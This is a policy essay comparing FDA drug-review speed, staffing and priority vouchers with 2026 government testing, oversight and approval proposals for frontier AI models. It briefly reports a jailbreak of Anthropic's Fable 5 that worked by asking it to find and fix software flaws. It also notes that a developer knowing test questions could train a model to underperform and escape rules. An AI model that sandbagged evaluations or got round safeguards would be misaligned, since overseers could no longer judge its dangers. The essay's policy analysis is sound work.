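The FDA approved a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy 54 days after submission, according to *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026). It had matched these fast reviews before, approving the HIV drug Crixivan in 42 days in 1996 and the leukemia drug Gleevec in 72 days in 2001. An existing program for cancer drugs with clear trial results had a median review time of 3.3 months from submission, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed*. Hernexeos and Tec-Dara were both in that program, and their times were close to its median, so the vouchers may have saved them little or no time.

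Foundayo is better evidence that the vouchers worked. It was a new chemical with an ordinary goal date of January 20, 2027, and the FDA approved it on April 1, 2026, 294 days early. In *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026), the agency called this the fastest approval of a new molecular entity (NME) since 2002. The pill works like drugs doctors have prescribed for about two decades, which made it easier to judge.

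FDA staff picked some of the early voucher drugs because they could review them quickly, two people told Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, an Associated Press report. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) noted that many of the products were not completely new. The average review time for voucher drugs is therefore a poor guide to how fast the FDA could review a typical drug.

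Staff described problems caused by the haste. Eli Lilly, which makes Foundayo, asked the FDA to check the application for completeness in one week instead of the usual 60 days, and they settled on two weeks. When reviewers said that key chemistry data seemed to be missing, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound, according to one person involved. The FDA's dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin, a drug for a rare disease that makes skin painfully sensitive to light, but still asked for more time. The agency rejected the drug. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposed the program, recounts the episode from press reports. Other drugs in the division must have waited, though nobody has published how long.

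Lawyers and officials also doubted that the program was legal. Congress had created the FDA's other fast routes, but information about this one was mostly on a website, and companies applied with a 350-word statement. Perrone's sources said that two senior officials declined to sign approvals under the program, and that a committee of agency leaders voted on approvals while staff reviewers did not. The FDA says each drug center kept the final decision. Dan Troy, the agency's top lawyer under George W. Bush, thought the commissioner had broad power to reorganize reviews but that a program created through press releases could end as easily as it began.

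Critics objected most strongly to the choice of drugs. Of the 22 that received vouchers, CSPI counted 10 from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and it found no stated reason for choosing 13. The agency issued three vouchers for psychedelic treatments six days after the president asked for them in an order. This pressure came from elected officials rather than from fees, as defenders of user fees had warned it could.

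It is too early to say whether the quick approvals were less safe. CSPI cites a study of drugs approved from 1997 to 2014 in which those on the FDA's faster routes had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. Many of those drugs were for serious diseases and had small trials, so speed is only one possible cause. In January 2026 the FDA delayed two voucher reviews, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

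The program slowed when its founder, Commissioner Makary, resigned in May 2026. By November the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, five of them after he left, but it had awarded no new vouchers since his resignation. Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, which the health department denied (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Career scientists again set the timelines for the nine drugs still under review.

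### Staff cuts

The vouchers arrived while the FDA was shrinking. In 2025 the government cut 3,500 of the agency's staff, and more than half of its senior leaders left, according to BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025). The health department said it had spared drug reviewers, but many left on their own. In the year to January 2026, the drug center lost a fifth of its staff. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025 it lost 746 people and hired six, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, in the newsletter of the consultancy The FDA Group.

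The effect on goal dates was smaller than you would expect from those numbers. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reports that the FDA met nearly all its goals for novel products in 2025. The agency approved 46 novel drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024, 55 in 2023 and 37 in 2022 (RAPS, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*).

The FDA showed signs of strain in the second half of the year. It missed 11% of its goal dates in the third quarter, up from an average of 4%, according to an analysis by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). Most decisions still came on schedule. RBC also calculated that 78% of approvals in the second half came on time, down from the usual 85% to 90%. This figure probably counts refusals against the agency as well as late decisions, because approvals (73%), complete responses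 (15%) and missed dates (11%) in the third quarter add up to almost 100%.

On June 17, 2025, Makary told a biotechnology conference that the FDA was "on track to meet all the PDUFA targets" (Fierce Pharma's *Marty Makary talks DOGE cuts, new voucher program*). That same day was the FDA's goal date for deciding on KalVista's drug for a rare swelling disorder. The agency had told the company days earlier that it would miss the date because of a heavy workload, and it approved the drug in early July.

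The cuts could have taken time to do damage, because reviewers had already begun many of the 2025 decisions and an agency under pressure can neglect work without deadlines to protect work with them. Because of staff departures and technical problems, the FDA could report official results for its small generic animal drug program only up to September 7, 2025. The fiscal year 2025 results for human drugs were still preliminary when the agency published them, with 1,526 submissions that counted toward its procedural goals still under review. If the FDA handled all of them on time, it could still meet 26 of the 30 goals. A staff shortage that builds slowly would show most clearly in fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

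### The 2025 shutdown

The federal government partly shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because a dispute had left it without a budget. The FDA could keep reviewing applications it already had, using fees left over from earlier years. It could not accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress had not yet specified the year's fee amount. The rule that Congress must first specify this amount is one of the triggers that protect the FDA's tax funding.

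The shutdown lasted 43 days, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported. At about 66 full-fee applications a year, roughly eight would have arrived in that time, though some companies may have hurried to submit in September. The official on-time figures did not include the delay to these applications, because the FDA's clock starts only when an application arrives.

A 43-day wait adds about 12% to the year that a company expects a standard review of a novel drug to take. On October 16 and November 6, while it still could not accept new applications that required a fee, the FDA announced its first 15 national priority vouchers. The same wait would have added 70% for a voucher drug with a two-month review target.

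## How governments reviewed AI models before release in 2026

In 2026 neither the United States nor Britain required companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. Officials in both countries tested models before launch, but developers took part voluntarily and could release a model whatever the testers found. The US government still intervened with two companies outside its testing program. In June a US export ban led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two newest ones. At about the same time, the government asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to hold back a release.

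### Frontier models and how often they appear

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because lawmakers need a definition they can measure, most have used the amount of computing that went into training. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and developers of such models have extra duties on testing, incident reports and cybersecurity. None of these laws requires approval before release.

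A developer can count the operations used to train a model without testing it, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In June 2026 the US government chose to look at a model's hacking ability instead. Hacking ability is closer to what worries officials, but they have to test a model to find out whether their rules cover it.

Release counts depend on what the counter treats as a separate model. These are minimums for the three main developers:

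| Developer | Models released | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Four, ending with Gemini 4 Neon | Seven weeks to November 18 |
| Anthropic | At least five: Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 23 weeks from June 9 to November 18 |
| OpenAI | At least two: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 23 weeks from June 12 to November 18 |

The Google count comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. The same November comparison includes the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the table. The earlier Anthropic dates come from a programmer's repost of the standing instructions Anthropic gives its models (Willison 2026). OpenAI appears to have released other models in between, since its version numbers jump.

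On these figures, Google DeepMind released a model every 12 days on average and Anthropic about every 32 days. Anthropic's interval would be about 40 days if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 counted as one model, since they have the same underlying capabilities and Fable has more safeguards. A reviewer might still have to assess them separately, because the safeguards also need testing.

### The executive order of June 2

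Until June, the main federal tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates models before release and publishes some of its findings, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Its parent agency had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for public reporting on the tests.

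Officials became more concerned in the spring, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic first gave it only to a limited group of companies and organizations so they could look for weaknesses before attackers did. By early May the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

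President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it that day, saying that parts of it could endanger the American lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft also reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this procedure:

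- Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for how capable a model is in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models."
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
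- The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Latham & Watkins note that the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to release a model to trusted partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could start testing on August 2, 60 days before the public release. The partners would have the model for the last 30 of those days.

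The order has no equivalent of the FDA's goal date. The procedure provides for at most thirty days, so a developer could offer only a week. The agencies do not have to reach a decision by the end of that period, and they share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate." Even the 1938 drug law was stricter, because officials could hold a drug back by asking for more data.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Ropes & Gray notes that an intelligence agency, not a civilian one, was given this job, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could leave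 gaps if big developers stayed out, the criteria were narrow or the review was too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to turn the order into a working framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

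*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it covered cybersecurity risks from the top American developers and left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open models were less capable than the best American ones, so the exemption may have done little harm at first. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can switch off one that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June.

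Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation criticized the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, accepted that the government might have good reason to classify the benchmark but saw no good reason to hide how the program worked. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the decision a "dangerous mistake." Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* quotes both.

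Chilson's distinction is useful, and drug regulation supports it. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape the rules. That is a reason to hide the questions, but not the timetable, the tests' general subjects or the consequences of a bad result. The FDA publishes its review goals, and it told COVID-19 vaccine makers in advance what evidence it wanted.

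Secrecy may also favor the largest companies, because a company that knows what reviewers want can prepare for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the reported exemption holds, open-source developers have less need to know the rules, and smaller developers of closed models would be at the greatest disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, nearly six weeks after the deadline, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

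### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June Anthropic released its newest technology as Mythos 5 for selected users and as Fable 5, which had more safeguards, for the general public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before June 9 | US and British officials, private testers and Anthropic's own staff try to break Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive and switches off both models |
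| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to both models |

The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days. More than 100 American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back after two weeks (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

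The letter did not explain the security concern. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It added that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak.

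This account comes from Anthropic, which stood to lose most. The government gave the company only verbal evidence and did not publish its own account. If Anthropic was right, a model with hundreds of millions of users was unavailable for nearly three weeks because of a finding that gave attackers almost no new abilities. If the government knew of something worse, weeks of testing before launch had missed it. Such testing could not have ruled out a more serious flaw. Anthropic said at launch that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would allow a wide range of forbidden uses, but that somebody probably would eventually.

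The government withheld and then restored the models without using a published standard. On June 30, when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5." Twenty-five days earlier, the Federal Register had printed the order ruling out mandatory preclearance.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the US had no set process for approving frontier models. The Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, argued that the government had created a disguised licensing system. Cato considered it worse than the FDA's, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and companies can dispute its decisions. It also argued that companies that skip the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for that, since Anthropic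 had worked with US testers for weeks and lost access anyway.

Politics may have played a part. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. This does not prove a political motive, but a published standard would have made it easier to check for one.

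Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts. After the controls ended, it promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the voluntary scheme could become an expectation, and for Anthropic it did so in four weeks.

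### The delay to GPT-5.6

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, published on July 1, that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The Cato Institute attributes the delayed release to a reported White House request. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it would have been considering the request while its closest rival's models were under export controls or had just become available again.

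The length of the delay and the standard for release are unclear. Cato complained that nobody knew what had made either company's model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. By contrast, an FDA complete response letter must list a drug's deficiencies.

### Britain's place in the order of testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Fable 5 in the same weeks as the American testers. On December 4 Transformer reported a September request that US agencies test new models before AISI does. The June order does not give American agencies priority over foreign ones.

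If the US agencies used their full 30 days and AISI needed two weeks, testing would take 30 days in parallel and 44 if AISI had to wait for the agencies to finish. In the second case, the developer would have to launch two weeks later or give AISI less time, and AISI has no power to delay the launch. Drug agencies have moved toward parallel review with the joint cancer drug reviews of Project Orbis.

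### Staff, money and time per model

Far less information is available about the testers than about the FDA, which reports its fee spending and staff every year. The NSA does not publish its budget or headcount. The June order provided no new money, and in July the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order required it to set up.

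The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, and Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. These sums covered different periods and purposes, and they do not show what either unit can spend now. In Gizmodo's view, a White House directive in June 2026 weakened CAISI.

The best public figure for testing time per model comes from Anthropic, which said that testers spent "thousands of hours in total" on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If that meant 4,000 hours over four weeks, it would equal the work of 25 full-time people. But the total includes time spent by US officials, AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own teams, so the government share could be small. For comparison, a single FDA meeting with a drug company around 2000 could take more than 500 hours of staff time.

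The testing hours also covered only some of the possible dangers. Fable's testers looked for ways around its safeguards, and the June order is about cyber capabilities. The order would not cover a model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Outside auditors by December 31

In late September the White House took a different approach with the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is based on independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the commitment. It began work in October and told developers to report incidents,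 according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They therefore address what a model might do on its own, whereas the June order mainly concerns how people might use one.

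Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have four weeks to hire an auditor but do not need minimum standards until a month later, so an auditor could start work before the standards exist. The companies will write those standards themselves, and each will hire its own auditor, whereas a drug company cannot choose its FDA reviewers and owes the same fee whatever they decide.

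## Proposals for an AI approval body and who would pay for it

The heads of the leading AI companies, a Nobel laureate and several members of Congress proposed firmer arrangements between June and December 2026. All of them want someone outside the company to judge a frontier model's dangers. They disagree about whether that outsider should be able to stop a release, and most have said little about how long a review would take or who would pay for it.

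### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street and licenses the people who work there. Its members' fees pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

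The body Hassabis proposes would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on its benchmarks, not by how much computing went into them. It would test those models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception, and update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from and whether it was open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

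Most of the money would "likely" come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted independent members to make up most of the board and the body to be running before the end of the year.

The 30 days in this plan limit how early a developer hands over its model and do not guarantee a decision. In the voluntary period, a developer could release its model on day 31 even if the testers had not finished, much as a drug could go on sale under the 1938 law if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. Once a pass became compulsory, an unfinished review would keep the model off the market, and the plan sets no deadline for the body's decision. Hassabis also does not say who would decide when the tests were reliable enough to be compulsory. The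 AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*.

The plan quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for a body reporting to the SEC. That proposal would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. According to Claims Journal's copy of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), it was unclear how the body would be funded or what tests it would run. In mid-September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and later that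 month the White House turned to auditors that each company hires itself.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn recounts complaints from Senator Elizabeth Warren that it favors the brokerages that fund it, and from a former head of enforcement that its fines are too low to change how large firms behave. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms high-risk in the first year it had the power to do so, though by SLCG's count at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises firms that bring or defend securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral. These criticisms concern how FINRA punishes misconduct, and it mainly polices firms that are already trading. Its record is therefore weak evidence of whether an industry-funded body would refuse to approve a product before sale. Drug review is a closer precedent for that.

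### An agency with power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government itself to be able to stop a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes his proposal as an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model from its first day. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei also wants mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That article appeared on June 10, two days before the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

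Anthropic's (2026) detailed framework, released with Amodei's essay, is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test their own models and publish the results when they released a more capable one. Every six months they would also publish a report on their models' overall risk, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of that report.

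The framework offers several ways to give an agency power over releases. In the main one, the agency could act if:

- a company had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe that the safeguards did not remove.

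The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. They could also give the agency weaker powers at first and add to them later.

A company could sell a model without prior approval, so this scheme is not premarket approval. The evaluator reviews a report every six months, so a model released a month after one report might not get an outside opinion for five months. But an agency that fell behind would not delay any releases, so companies would have no reason to press it for speed. The restriction on the agency's own judgment also means that if government testers found a danger that both the company and its evaluator had missed, the agency could do nothing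 until one of them changed its assessment.

Eight days before Anthropic published its proposal, OpenAI published one in which the outside evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Altman has separately suggested a US-led international forum, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, that would certify countries and companies.

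### Proof of safety before release

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, wants something closer to the drug model. In a podcast released on October 6, he said that a company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and he thought AI should face at least that requirement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He did not describe an agency, a timetable or a source of funds.

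The billion dollars Hinton cites is almost entirely the company's own spending on trials. The FDA's full application fee is $4.6 million, less than 0.5% of that. Developers would therefore bear most of the expense of an FDA for AI, because producing the evidence would cost far more than reviewing it.

It is much less clear what evidence an AI developer would have to provide. Drug companies have needed adequate and well-controlled studies since 1962. For AI, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three authors, including former chief AI officials of the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute. Benchmarks stop being informative once every model scores near the top, and a model can change after it is tested. An agency that demanded proof of safety without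 defining it could refuse every model, or approve whatever it was under pressure to approve. Hinton's rule would rightly put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about its model, but the rule could not work until somebody wrote the standard.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on July 23, is the most developed bill. It relies on private verifiers that the Commerce Department would license. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a developer would have to hire one if it had revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years. The verifier would assess the company's safeguards continuously and could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would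 have 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court.

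A late FDA decision keeps a drug off the market, but if the government missed a deadline under this bill, its order would expire and the model would return to the market. That gives the government a strong reason to finish its work and the company a reason to stall.

The bill would also make such an order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, every order would have to explain the concern behind it. Each would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. But officials could still try export controls on other grounds, so the clause would not rule out another episode like the one in June.

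The official summary includes no fees and no review period before release. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model's risks by the day it deployed the model. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill, a state or federal attorney general could also ask a court to block a product if a verifier found it too dangerous to release. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it and was still pending in September.

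In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block AI models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts on testing.

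Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a package that Targeted News Service reported the same day. He had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that Congress should require independent monitors inside AI companies. Because the session is about to end, the bill has little chance of becoming law before the new Congress meets in January, when Schiff would have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act would also have to be reintroduced if the House does not act on it in December.

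The table sets the designs beside the FDA's drug review:

| Design | Who decides | Power to block | Review period | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Federal agency | Yes, until it approves | 6 or 10 months, plus 60 days for novel drugs | About three-quarters fees |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body | Not at first, later yes | Up to 30 days before release | Mostly industry |
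| Anthropic | Federal agency, using evaluators' findings | Yes, perhaps through a court | None before release | Pooled industry or government money for evaluators |
| Hinton | A regulator | Yes, until convinced | Not stated | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, on a verifier's warning or the secretary's own finding | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | None before release | Developer retains the verifier |
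| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government | Yes, subject to court challenge | Not stated | Not stated |

Of the new designs here, only Hassabis's and Hinton's would require a pass before sale, and only Hassabis has specified a number of days for it.

### Companies that pay their own judges

Critics of industry funding most often compare it with credit ratings. A company or bank that sells a bond pays an agency to rate the bond's safety, and buyers rely on the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies competing for sellers' business gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. The Council on Foreign Relations paper calls this the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

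Much of the harm comes from letting sellers choose their raters. Suppose three licensed verifiers each have an independent 20% chance of approving a certain dangerous model. If an official picked the verifier at random, the model would be approved 20% of the time. If the developer could sound out all three and hire one that would approve the model, it would be approved 49% of the time, even though no verifier had lowered its standard for money. Verifiers that wanted repeat business would probably also become more lenient.

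Drug companies cannot choose their reviewer, because every application goes to the FDA and the fees go into a common fund. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the credit-rating model, since each developer would hire its own verifier. Licensing would exclude the worst verifiers, and Congress's auditor would report every year on whether verifiers had stayed independent of the industry. But only a handful of companies would be big enough to need a verifier, so a verifier might have one or two clients and lose most of its income if one left. Anthropic's framework addresses this problem more directly. It suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common fund pay them.

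Pooling the money removes the reason to please any one company but not the reason to please the industry. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would therefore split the work into three separately financed parts: specifications, shared testing tools and evaluation. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for the testing tools, which every evaluator would use.

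This division suits AI better than it would suit drugs. Congress wrote the FDA's standard of evidence into law thirty years before fees began, and the minutes of the fee negotiations show no bargaining over it. An AI body would have to write its standard while spending the companies' money. A company that influenced that standard would not need to influence later decisions.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, offers accounting as a precedent in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. After the SEC refused to recognize its rules, the industry gave up control in 2001. Members of the new board work full-time, have left their firms, and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able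 to veto appointments to the foundation, but not the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's rules.

Gadinis prefers this to a federal agency because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The worry is reasonable, since several of the FDA's priority vouchers went to companies with White House pricing deals. But the accounting board became independent only because a government agency insisted on it, and that took more than a quarter of a century. AI companies could set up a similar board much faster if governments demanded it from the start.

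### Would Congress pay instead?

Supporters of industry funding argue that taxpayers will not provide enough. The FDA's record supports this argument, since it missed its legal deadline for reviewing drugs almost every time during the thirty years it depended on Congress for money. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, has had little money or stability. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, according to Kahn.

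In June the House science committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another June draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately each year.

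Taxes can pay for faster review when a government wants it, as they did for drugs in Canada after 2003. Foreign governments may also trust the results only if the reviews are publicly funded. A Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that allies will be reluctant to accept an American body funded by AI companies as a judge of international standards.

### How AI fees would differ from drug fees

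Drug fees come from many companies. At 2027 rates, even a drugmaker that owed 100 program fees would supply less than 3% of the FDA's base amount for the year. If the six companies that signed the September commitment split an AI body's budget equally, each would supply about 17%. Stigler's theory predicts that a small group with large stakes, like these six, will organize easily. Their rivalry might help keep the body strict, because each would object if it treated another leniently.

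If the law made membership compulsory, FINRA-style membership fees could, like drug fees, be owed regardless of what the body decided. But during the voluntary period Hassabis proposes, a company that disliked a finding could withdraw both its models and its funding. This would leave the body weakest in its first months, while it was setting its tests.

Charging a fee for each model would give developers a reason to describe a new model as an update, and would make the approval body's income rise and fall with the number of releases. The FDA reduced similar swings in its income by shifting toward yearly program fees. An AI body could charge each frontier developer a yearly share of its revenue, which would also keep fees low for small companies without a separate waiver.

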